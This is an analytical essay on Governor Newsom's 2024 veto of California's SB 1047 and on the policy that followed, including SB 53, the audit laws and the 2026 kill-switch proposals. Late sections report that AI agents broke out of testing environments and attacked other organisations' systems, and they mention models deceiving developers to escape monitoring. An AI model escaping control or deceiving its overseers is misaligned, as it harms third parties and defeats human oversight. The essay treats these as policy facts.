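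Ambition could also have led Newsom to sign. SB 1047 polled well, and signing it would have given him a good story about standing up to large companies. Transformer added that voters had indicated they would hold him personally responsible for a future AI catastrophe. A presidential hopeful would prefer a veto only if he worried more about losing donors than losing these benefits. Many politicians might make that choice, but nobody has produced evidence that Newsom did.

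There is even less evidence that personal rivalry led Newsom to veto the bill. The rivalry Politico described was between Wiener and Nancy Pelosi. Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress and seemed likely to compete with her daughter to succeed her. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, opposed SB 1047, and Politico reported that many people saw her opposition as an attempt to undercut Wiener.

The reporting does not support the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favour to Pelosi or to weaken Wiener. Pelosi also had ordinary reasons to oppose it, since her district is in San Francisco and other Democrats from the region opposed it. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that powerful people had not wanted to give Wiener a big win, but added that "we can't know". A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Wiener.

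### The case for taking him at his word

Mowshowitz looked for people who believed the governor's letter and found only Ball, who believed at least some of it. The day after the veto, Ball (2024) warned readers in *What Comes After SB 1047?* not to assume that Newsom had given up on regulating AI. He pointed to the other AI bills that Newsom had signed and to the passage in the letter where Newsom agreed with Wiener about not waiting for a catastrophe. Ball did not welcome the prospect of more regulation, because he expected use-based rules to overwhelm businesses with paperwork. He thought California had already begun to regulate this way by requiring companies that wanted state contracts to document their uses of generative AI.

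Ball also thought the veto was right, for a reason Newsom had not given. He said the public debate had dealt seriously with liability but hardly touched the other major provisions, such as a requirement that data centres check their customers' identity, so the bill was "biting off more than it could chew".

The argument for the veto would be just as strong or weak if Newsom had been thinking only about donors, and Wiener could be right that the veto left the public less safe even if Newsom believed every word of his letter. Evidence about a governor's motives helps people predict what he will do next, but it is little help in judging whether a particular bill deserved to become law.

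Ball saw no contradiction between believing that Newsom wanted to regulate AI and suspecting him of choosing a quiet afternoon for the veto. Most political decisions probably have mixed motives. A governor can think a bill is badly designed and find it easier to veto because his friends and donors dislike it too. He may not know himself which consideration mattered more. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, made a similar but more flattering point, telling Politico that the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the technology industry and that protecting the public and encouraging innovation was not "a binary choice".

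Those who distrusted the letter disagreed about how much of it to distrust. Alexander expected nothing from the committee Newsom set up and compared its search for better rules to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer. Mowshowitz thought the complaint about small models was nonsense, but he had no doubt that Newsom would regulate AI in some form and worried that the governor would do it badly.

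## Was the veto a refusal to regulate or a postponement, and what bill was expected next?

Commentators disagreed about whether Newsom had ended California's attempt to regulate frontier AI or only delayed it. Some saw a refusal to regulate. Transformer wrote that SB 1047 might one day look like "a missed opportunity of historic proportions", and Gary Marcus saw a signal that nobody would hold Silicon Valley to account. Others thought Newsom had postponed regulation until someone wrote a different bill, and several of them predicted what that bill would contain.

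### What Newsom had committed himself to

The case for reading the veto as a postponement starts with Newsom's veto letter, in which he wrote that "California will not abandon its responsibility" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". In a press release the same day, he promised to work "thoughtfully — and swiftly" toward a solution, and his office named the three academics who would help.

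These promises left Newsom leeway. "May well be" is not a commitment, and he added "especially absent federal action by Congress", so he could have dropped the idea if Congress had acted. He promised to look for a path forward that included legislation, but not to sign any. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* called the working group an "olive branch" and noted that Newsom had not explained what its guardrails would look like or when they would take effect.

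The three advisers were no more specific, and none of them mentioned a bill. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar spoke of "sustained, careful judgment", Jennifer Tour Chayes of protecting people from bad actors and grave harms, and Fei-Fei Li of relying on scientific evidence. The press release described both guardrails for "deploying" generative AI and an analysis of frontier models in the same sentence, so a reader could have expected a law about uses or a law about models.

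The best evidence for reading the veto as a postponement is that Newsom rejected two arguments he could have used to end the matter. Andrew Ng believed that catastrophic risks were speculative, and Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that national security was a job for Washington. Either position would have pleased Newsom's allies, but he explicitly rejected both, without naming Ng or Lofgren. This gave the bill's supporters sentences that they could quote back to him the following year.

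### Gathering evidence or gaining control

If the veto was a postponement, Newsom may have wanted to learn more before deciding what to sign, or he may have wanted more influence over the next bill. Few of the people who saw it as a postponement said which motive they had in mind.

In his veto letter, Newsom presented the delay as a search for evidence. Wanting evidence was reasonable in September 2024, when no model had yet reached SB 1047's cost threshold. Such a search normally has a question and an end date. Newsom's question was roughly how fast AI systems' capabilities and risks were growing, but he set no deadline for the analysis and did not say which findings would persuade him to sign a bill.

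The delay also gave Newsom more control. Once the legislature has passed a policy bill, a governor can only sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature, and Newsom's office had apparently not tried to shape SB 1047 earlier. By appointing advisers who would publish recommendations before the legislature finished its next bill, he could influence the text from the start. Any legislator who ignored those recommendations would risk another veto. A news report that Mowshowitz quoted in thezvi described the plan as an effort with leading researchers to develop "new legislation he is willing to support".

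Senator Scott Wiener planned to introduce a new bill before the governor's advisers delivered their recommendations, which were due in the summer of 2025. Early that year he told KQED that the bill could include some or all of the recommendations, but added, "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill." He wanted the bill before the legislature when the advisers reported, so that their work would amend it rather than replace it. Newsom's office did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

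Control over a bill's wording is mostly useful to a governor who expects to sign it, so Newsom's wish for control is less damning than it may sound. He could also have used that control to weaken a bill or delay it until it was too late to pass, and in October 2024 nobody outside his office could tell which he intended.

### Lawyers and think tanks expected a sequel

Within days, law firms were describing the veto as a postponement, because their clients needed to know whether to keep preparing for regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) said the veto was "not the end of potential California regulation". The firm wrote that AI developers would meanwhile have to regulate themselves and prepare for the next wave of bills. It contrasted their position with that of companies in the European Union, where the AI Act would begin to restrict some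 systems in February 2025.

The law firm Linklaters was more specific, predicting that a safety bill revised to meet the concerns in Newsom's letter "could very well make its way onto the governor's desk" and that the outcome might then be different. It considered an override of the veto highly unlikely. These are modest predictions, and law firms have a commercial reason to tell clients that more rules are coming. Still, Linklaters expected another bill on AI safety, not just more laws on deepfakes, which is more than Newsom had promised.

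John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, welcomed the delay itself. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, Bailey (2024) warned against treating the veto as "a free pass for the AI industry". He accepted that AI systems can amplify bias and that some studies had found models behaving deceptively, but he wanted research to come first, including basic work on how the models function. He also wanted more transparency and for companies to do more to educate legislators. He counted more than 694 AI-related bills in 45 states that year, some of them badly informed.

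Bailey's main argument was that delaying AI also causes harm, sometimes including deaths, because it slows work on new drugs and rare diseases. That harm is real, but SB 1047 would have caused it only to the extent that its tests and audits delayed the largest models. His comparison of the bill's liability provisions to penalising carmakers for accidents is less convincing, because carmakers do pay when a defect causes an accident, and they have to meet safety standards before they sell a car.

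Bailey also saw the veto as part of a broader shift away from talk of existential and catastrophic risk. That reading does not fit the veto letter, in which Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. A policy of "research first" also needs a way to decide when there has been enough research. Scientists may take decades to understand how large models work, so Bailey's version of the delay could easily have become permanent.

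### Four lessons from Carnegie

Kohler and Klaus wrote the most detailed advice for whoever drafted the next bill. Their commentary for Carnegie California, published nine days after the veto, drew four lessons:

1. The debate should stop treating innovation and safety as a zero-sum trade-off. Opponents of regulation should state how severe, likely and imminent they think the harms are, and supporters should state how far they are willing to burden or curtail the development of models.
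2. A future bill should keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. Companies need room to experiment, but the state should set a mandatory minimum of transparency and diligence.
3. Legislators should pay more attention to existing tort law. The argument could then move from whether to impose liability to what careful developers should do.
4. Some of the bill's less discussed ideas deserve another look, especially annual outside audits and statements of compliance.

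None of these lessons follows Newsom's criticisms very closely. Kohler and Klaus did not propose lowering the size threshold or replacing model-based regulation with rules about uses. They thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that worried open-source developers. Wiener had changed both by August, but many engineers had already made up their minds. This suggests, though Kohler and Klaus only hint at it, that the first draft of a controversial bill matters more than its author may expect.

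The first lesson is the most useful because it would have exposed what people really disagreed about. Kohler and Klaus quoted a warning from Anthropic that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". Anyone who believed that would see a year's delay as a serious risk, but it would hardly matter to someone who thought the danger was twenty years away. In his letter, Newsom called for action before a catastrophe but did not estimate when one might happen, so readers can't tell how risky he thought the delay was.

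### From a setback to "a big step forward"

Wiener called the veto a setback on Sunday, but by Monday he was emphasising what he had gained. In Bloomberg's *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue ‘Not Going Away’* (2024), he described the working group and Newsom's acknowledgement of catastrophic risk as "a big step forward". He said "We are going to get the job done" but declined to say whether he would reintroduce the bill.

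He was more careful with Politico, saying the veto would be "a win in the long run" only if "actual, tangible policy" followed. So he was not saying that the veto was good or that he trusted Newsom to follow through.

Wiener's change of tone is also weak evidence about Newsom's intentions. Newsom would remain governor until January 2027, so Wiener needed his signature on any new bill before then, and publicly accusing him of bad faith would not have helped. Treating Newsom's words as a promise also made it more awkward for him to go back on them. The conciliatory statement by Anthropic's Jack Clark probably served the same purpose.

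### Was the committee for show?

Scott Alexander thought the promise was empty. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Newsom "obviously has no plan" for a stricter bill that also covered small models, so by rejecting SB 1047 for regulating too little, the governor was "ensuring that nothing gets regulated at all". Alexander saw the committee as cover, which explains the comparison with O. J. Simpson. He also quoted a report that Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, had invested in Li's startup.

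The argument wrongly infers from the lack of a stricter bill that there would be no bill at all. Newsom could have had no intention of regulating small models and still have been willing to sign a weaker law about large ones, or one that put less liability on developers. A committee can also matter even if the governor appointed it insincerely. If three well-known academics recommend something at his request, he will find it embarrassing to ignore them, and the California Governor's Office cited the committee's report when Newsom signed SB 53.

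Alexander rejected the view that Newsom wanted only to postpone regulation, but he expected much the same result as the people who accepted it. He was one of the most optimistic of the bill's supporters. "So one specific governor vetoed one specific bill," he wrote. "So what?" He expected "the actual policy victory" the next year, or else in one of the two years after that, because most Californians and an even larger share of the legislature already agreed with his side.

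### Why Dean Ball feared the next bill

Dean Ball called the veto "wise" in *What Comes After SB 1047?* but spent most of the essay worrying about what would replace the bill. He was sure there would be "a subsequent chapter" and thought California would probably remain the center of debate over American AI policy for at least another year. One plausible next step was use-based regulation, which Timothy Lee and others had recommended as an alternative to SB 1047.

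In its extreme form, Ball wrote, this would mean government rules for every industrial use of AI. A milder version would require businesses to complete an impact assessment before using an algorithm for a "high-stakes" decision. Ball thought the meaning of "high stakes" would expand until it covered practically everything valuable, as he believed had happened with "critical infrastructure". In American policy, that term covers not just the most important infrastructure, such as power plants, but almost all infrastructure and much else, including financial services, casinos and ballparks.

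Ball then asked readers to imagine having to file paperwork whenever they wanted to do something new with a computer. They would have to explain that the new use had no adverse effect on decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice, even if it was unrelated to them. He said one of Newsom's executive orders had already put California's contractors in this position.

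The contractor example is weaker evidence than Ball wanted it to be, because a state that buys services is a customer, and customers often ask suppliers how they do their work. A company that dislikes the paperwork can sell to someone else, but it cannot opt out of a law that applies to every business in California. Still, the example does show that Newsom's administration was comfortable with this kind of rule, and Ball's point about definitions is a good one. Each disclosure form seems minor to the official who adds it, so little stops the forms from accumulating.

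Ball underestimated the political obstacles to use-based regulation. Weeks earlier, a bill on discrimination by AI systems had failed in the same legislature that passed SB 1047. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble and the drugmaker Pfizer. None of these companies was likely to train a $100 million model, but they all make decisions about people. A use-based bill gives every business that uses AI a reason to lobby, while SB 1047 directly threatened only a handful of developers and their investors. LAist reported that a similar bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, stalled in September 2025 with more than 70 opponents.

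### "One of the biggest regulatory own goals in history"

Ball opposed SB 1047 and Zvi Mowshowitz supported it, but both feared the same outcome from the veto. In thezvi, Mowshowitz warned opponents that they were celebrating one of the biggest own goals in the history of regulation. He predicted that Newsom would sign more AI bills, with more impact than those he had signed in 2024.

If Newsom pursued use-based rules, Mowshowitz expected something like the EU's AI Act, with a growing list of things that anyone deploying AI had to prevent or ensure, much of it vague and concerned with minor harms. He thought such rules would be harsher than SB 1047 in two ways. First, SB 1047 required reasonable care, while many other AI bills ordered people to achieve or prevent a result. Second, under SB 1047 it mattered whether a model had made a real difference to an attacker, while a regime based on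 the idea that small models are dangerous too would probably judge every model against an absolute standard.

Startups, academics and open-source developers would then lose the exemption they had under SB 1047. Mowshowitz pointed to AB 2013, the law on training data that Newsom had just signed. It does not mention open source, so it applies to anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, and he assumed it would also apply to most people who fine-tune one. AB 2013 shows how easily a legislature can write an AI law without a size threshold, though it isn't quite an example of what he was warning about, because it regulates developers rather than uses.

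The policy analyst Samuel Hammond made the argument more bluntly on X. He thought Newsom wanted a bill that covered all AI models, big and small, and wrote that SB 1047's opponents would "regret not accepting the narrow approach when they had the chance". He blamed the slogan that safety is not a property of models, the idea behind Lee's case for regulating finished systems. He predicted that California's next attempt would "no doubt be SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", meaning a broad bill shaped by the actors' union and other groups that felt threatened by AI.

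Mowshowitz was less certain than Hammond about where Newsom would end up, and listed several ways the governor might come around. A much more capable model, such as GPT-5, could change everything, or an incident could make AI matter more to voters. The people who influenced Newsom might change their minds once they saw what use-based rules looked like. Newsom might also have misunderstood the difference between regulating models and regulating uses, and could come to understand it. In a good outcome, the state would return with a better model-based bill.

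These exceptions make parts of his forecast hard to refute, because it allows for either a good or a bad bill in 2025. He made a firmer claim that SB 1047 was "probably" the best written and most "light touch" bill its opponents were ever going to get. A later frontier AI law that required less of developers would count against that claim.

### Ball's proposal to split the bill

Ball proposed an alternative to both SB 1047 and use-based rules. If the bill had tried to do too much at once, its supporters could split it into smaller pieces and debate each on its merits. He suggested three: audits for frontier models, whistleblower protection for employees of frontier laboratories, and transparency requirements for the laboratories. He bet that "something sensible would emerge" if people put real effort into any one of these.

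He left out liability, the part of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest, as well as the shutdown requirement and the identity checks on data centres' customers. His list was therefore a weaker bill as well as a more manageable one. SB 53 later included two of the three items on his list, transparency rules and whistleblower protection, but not outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

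The forecasts differ enough that no single bill could have proved them all right:

| Who | What they expected after the veto | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linklaters | A reformed AI safety bill could reach Newsom, and he might sign it | No such bill before he leaves office, or a second veto |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Nothing useful from Newsom's committee, but a law by 2027 at the latest | A law based on the committee's work, or no law by the end of 2027 |
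| Ball, in *What Comes After SB 1047?* | A drift toward paperwork for everyone who uses AI, unless people push back | Use-based bills keep failing without much of a campaign against them |
| Ball, on splitting the bill | Serious work on audits, whistleblowers or transparency would produce a sensible measure | A narrow bill on one of these meets the same opposition and fails |
| Mowshowitz, in thezvi | More AI laws with more impact than those of 2024, and probably none as light as SB 1047 | A frontier AI law that asks less of developers |
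| Hammond, quoted in thezvi | A broad bill driven by unions as California's next attempt | A next attempt that again covers only frontier developers |

### Should AI safety advocates join forces with unions?

Some of SB 1047's supporters were considering whether to back the kind of bill Hammond called a "bill from hell." Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has close ties to the effective altruism movement, asked on X whether, after failing with a narrow bill, people worried about existential risk should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill." The bill would combine SB 1047 with measures on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

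Ball heard something close to a threat when one of the bill's co-sponsors talked about returning with "new allies", which he took to mean people like the dockworkers who were about to strike at American ports. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he described the mood among some supporters as "a kind of revenge arc". He thought it had already started with SB 1047, when Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA. Some of those actors dismissed catastrophic risk but supported the bill anyway, in Ball's view because they liked anything that hurt AI.

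Ball admitted that a broad alliance might work, since the public distrusted AI and politicians liked to regulate. But he thought that joining "the unions and the misinformation crusaders" would turn the AI safety movement into the anti-technology movement its critics had always said it was. He considered the movement generally supportive of technological progress, and credited it with seeing the importance of AI before many others, including himself. He asked for compromise and restraint instead, and admitted that he might be "hopelessly naïve".

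Mowshowitz wrote that he was "110% with Dean Ball here", though his position differed slightly. He was willing to work with people who cared about deepfakes or copyright, and to accept stronger rules there than he thought ideal, as long as the bill also dealt with catastrophic risk. He would not support a bill just because it was destructive. He also worried that safety advocates would be outnumbered in a large coalition, and that their partners might write the bills and leave out catastrophic risk altogether.

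Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation complained to the Los Angeles Times that Newsom thought "regulations, even smart regulations" got in the way of going fast, and her members feared that AI would take their jobs. But Wiblin's idea has a practical weakness, because union support did not guarantee Newsom's signature. Newsom had twice vetoed the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks. The companies that had defeated the discrimination bill would also have opposed an omnibus bill, as would the AI developers that fought SB 1047.

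Alexander was more open to the alliance. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never accept people like him as allies. The fight over SB 1047 had changed his mind. Jacobin had covered the bill sympathetically, and Nathan Robinson, who edits the socialist magazine Current Affairs, had written that he no longer thought most claims about AI's power were hype. Alexander suspected that socialists had taken safety advocates for industry stooges until they saw them oppose Silicon Valley billionaires. He conceded that the Jacobin article was imperfect evidence, since its author, Garrison Lovely, was himself an effective altruist.

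SB 1047's supporters had never been only people worried about extinction. Alexander described one co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, as an ordinary progressive non-profit that wanted to share the benefits of AI widely. It had contributed CalCompute, and "someone made some kind of deal" to put what both groups wanted in one bill. The choice was therefore about how large the coalition should be and who would lead it.

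Alexander proposed comparing Ball's offer with the socialists' and taking the better one. Ball's looked poor to him. Supporters had already watered down SB 1047, and he quoted a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise." Alexander thought the big technology companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented the bill. He asked whether there was "some hidden group of opponents" who would change their minds if supporters weakened the bill slightly more, and thought it was up to Ball to show that there was.

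The question was a fair one for Ball, because his essay named no company or investor that would support even one of the three pieces. But supporters did not need to win over a group. They had majorities in both houses and lacked only Newsom's signature, so he was the opponent whose terms they needed to learn. He had not stated those terms in his letter.

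## Which readings have later events supported?

Newsom did much of what he had promised on the day of the veto. His three advisers published a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June. The legislature passed Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Signing it disproved the view that he had refused to regulate frontier AI at all. It was weaker evidence that he had meant the objections in his veto letter, because SB 53 has several of the features he had complained about.

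### What the advisers recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm without proper safeguards, and that models had become much better at reasoning since the veto. It was written for a working group led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li. Its 23 authors included Dawn Song, whose roadmap Andrew Ng had recommended in his victory letter, and Ian Klaus of Carnegie California, who had asked legislators to keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach.

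Teri Olle and Scott Alexander were both too pessimistic about the advisers. Olle had doubted that anything meaningful would come from people who had spoken out against the bill, and Alexander had treated the committee as a joke. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the advisers strongly recommended that third parties verify companies' assessments of their own safety, and they also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. SB 1047 had contained versions of all three measures.

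The advisers also answered what Newsom had called the key question, whether a model's size should decide who is regulated. The news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reported their objections that training needs change all the time and that a threshold based on computation ignores how people use models. But they accepted such a threshold as an "initial filter" for finding companies that might deserve closer scrutiny. This gives some support to Newsom's view that size is a poor measure of risk, and also to the view of the bill's supporters that it is an easy way to decide whom to examine first.

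### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it replaces the $100 million cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. A company that trains such a model and earns more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. A developer with less revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

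The law kept whistleblower protection, incident reports, enforcement by the attorney general and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. It dropped the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it set no particular standards for what companies disclosed. Companies only had to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risks.

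A company could therefore publish a weak framework and still comply with SB 53, provided it followed the framework and described it honestly. Anthony Aguirre said in 2024 that SB 1047 "simply aimed" to hold companies to their own promises. His description fits SB 53 fairly well, though it understated what SB 1047 would have required.

SB 53 had been stronger earlier in 2025. The committee listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" since the committee last voted on it. They had, for example:

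- removed independent audits, which would not have started until 2030
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- excluded models below the computing threshold
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections

In his veto letter, Newsom called for "severe" consequences for bad actors. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

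Opponents of SB 1047 had good reason to prefer SB 53, especially if they cared about open-weight models. Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a transparency report. But the law does not forbid the release and, unlike SB 1047, does not require the developer to prevent other people's modified versions from causing critical harm. Timothy Lee's fear that Meta's lawyers would veto the next large Llama model has much less basis under SB 53.

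It is harder to tell whether the veto also helped innovation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the state with 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, the same figure as in the veto letter a year earlier. The unchanged number might mean that the industry had held its position or that nobody had updated the list, but either way it can't show what would have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

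### What became of the objection about small models

SB 53 excludes the small models that Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring, and it places lighter duties on some developers of large models. An earlier version covered some models below the computing threshold, but legislators removed that coverage before Newsom signed the bill.

The other factors in his veto letter, such as whether a model is used in high-risk environments or with sensitive data, do not determine who has duties under SB 53 either. A large developer has to publish a framework whether its customers use the model to run a power grid or to draft emails.

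His defenders could reply that a crude threshold is acceptable in a law that demands little, because covering a harmless model places only a small burden on its developer. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, which makes the threshold easier to correct. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that Newsom cared more about how much the law demanded than about which models it covered. Zvi Mowshowitz and Kelsey Piper suspected something close to this when they said he would not have signed a broader version of SB 1047.

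SB 53 therefore counts against the idea that Newsom's objection about small models decided the veto, but it doesn't show that the objection was insincere. He might have believed it in 2024 and changed his mind when his advisers accepted computing thresholds as a first filter, or he might have thought an imperfect law was better than none.

### Chatbots and other uses of AI

If Newsom had wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of models, bills on particular uses should have fared better with him. The best test was AB 1064, two weeks after he signed SB 53. The bill would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, which are designed to act like friends. It covered a specific use and an obviously vulnerable group, and it did not depend on what a model had cost to train.

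In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots. He supported its aim but objected that the restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using the chatbots at all. On the same day he signed SB 243, a narrower bill on companion chatbots. So he had no general preference for rules based on how AI is used over rules based on the model itself. On both frontier models and chatbots, he rejected a demanding bill, praised its purpose and signed a milder one.

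Newsom went further on 10 September 2026, when he signed 13 bills on children and technology. Under the new laws, companies must assess risks before they launch chatbots and can be fined up to $1 million for each child harmed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that he signed dozens of AI bills that month, including some to protect workers and people who live near data centres.

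Dean Ball and Mowshowitz had feared that use-based regulation would replace a model-based bill, but California adopted both kinds. The risk assessments required by the chatbot laws resemble the paperwork that Ball predicted people would have to complete before using computers in new ways. But these laws apply to companies that offer chatbots to the public, not to a dentist who buys scheduling software. Ball most feared a general rule for everyone who uses AI in important decisions, which failed in the legislature in 2024 and stalled again in 2025.

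### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that revived SB 1047's idea of outside audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework "voluntary" and says it codifies one of the main recommendations of the governor's panel. The second claim is half true, because the advisers wanted outsiders to verify what companies claimed about themselves, and SB 813 makes this easier but does not ensure it.

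The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted in July that several bills had proposed compulsory audits and that California had enacted none of them. Technology trade associations opposed even the voluntary version. Newsom signed it anyway, which is some evidence that he did not simply take instructions from them, although a law that requires nothing of companies is fairly easy to sign over their objections.

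Even with Newsom's order to hurry, the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish this framework's criteria for verification organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The first audits under SB 1047 would have been due well over a year earlier. Wiener's description of the veto as a setback for oversight looks strongest here, because two years after the veto California had no compulsory audit and was still deciding who would be qualified to do a voluntary one.

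### The kill switch returns

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of other organisations. On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a "change of tune", because some of the measures he wanted the agencies to study had been in SB 1047. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* also traced the idea of a kill switch to SB 1047.

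The order itself required nothing of AI companies. The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, went much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists compulsory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Compared with the earlier bills, the proposals look like this:

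| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes a protocol and must take reasonable care | Developer publishes its own framework and follows it | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None required | The same ability, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
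| Incident reports | Required, including for some cases of a model acting on its own | Usually within 15 days, mostly after actual harm | Within 48 hours for critical incidents, with more kinds of incident included |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | No limit | State may set limits |

On several points the proposals are stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. They also bring contractors back into the whistleblower protections and widen the reporting rules, reversing two of the cuts that legislators had made to SB 53. The 2026 panel saw a weakness in SB 1047's audits, because each developer would have hired its own auditor, and suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

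The proposals also lend some support to Newsom's complaint about smaller models. His office said that the baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies". If legislators take that phrase literally, small developers will have duties they would not have had under SB 1047, as Samuel Hammond warned in 2024. But it comes from a press release, and the shutdown duty is meant for developers of large systems, so a final bill could easily exempt everyone else.

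None of this was law by late November. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom was due to leave office in January. Xavier Becerra, who had just won the election to succeed him, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters.

### Did the veto leave the public less safe?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener said that "we are all less safe as a result", according to The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). The break-ins of 2026 seem to support him, since they involved powerful models escaping their developers' control. CalMatters and CBS News both connected the order to the vetoed bill, but neither claimed that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins.

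SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. The agents escaped during testing, and the bill would have required more testing. A careful auditor might have noticed that the test environments were not secure, but the audit might also have covered only paperwork. The shutdown requirement would have helped only if someone at the company had noticed the attack in time to shut the agents down.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that SB 1047 might have given the state a right to hear about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts no one would usually fall outside this definition. SB 1047 would have covered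 some cases of a model acting without a user's request, which might have included such break-ins. Legislators narrowed the reporting rules in 2025 to satisfy opponents, and a year later Newsom issued an order seeking ways to widen them.

On the other side of the argument, CalMatters reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the November report to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents. Dan Hendrycks and the Carnegie commentators had said that developers could already be liable without SB 1047. If Bonta wins, the veto will have reduced the state's power to act after a disaster less than Wiener feared, but the case can't replace the duties that the bill would have imposed on developers before one.

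### How people spoke of the veto afterwards

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) mentions neither SB 1047 nor his veto. Newsom wrote that he had asked experts for a report "last fall", and that it gave the state "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". Readers who didn't know about the earlier bill would think the process had begun with the report. He also asked legislators to align the law with any federal standards Congress might adopt, a concession to people who had wanted the federal government to regulate AI.

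According to ArcaMax, Newsom said that SB 53 struck the right balance because the state had worked with AI companies without "submitting to industry". He was evidently aware of the accusation that he had submitted to industry, though his letters never mention it.

Newsom's advisers stayed close to the official account. In a joint statement that the Governor published, Cuéllar, Li and Chayes said that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The wording is careful, since the law included no outside verification and so only partly met the standard of "trust but verify".

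Wiener changed his tone more than anyone. In 2024 he complained that Newsom's office had not engaged with his. When Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener thanked him for convening the working group and for "working with us to refine the legislation". In February 2026 Broadband Breakfast reported that Wiener had told a conference in Washington that opposition to SB 53 was healthy because it showed the law was "actually doing something". After the order of September 2026, according to CalMatters, he praised Newsom again but implied that he had been right in 2024, saying he was glad the "strong AI safety framework" he had laid out that year was still guiding policy.

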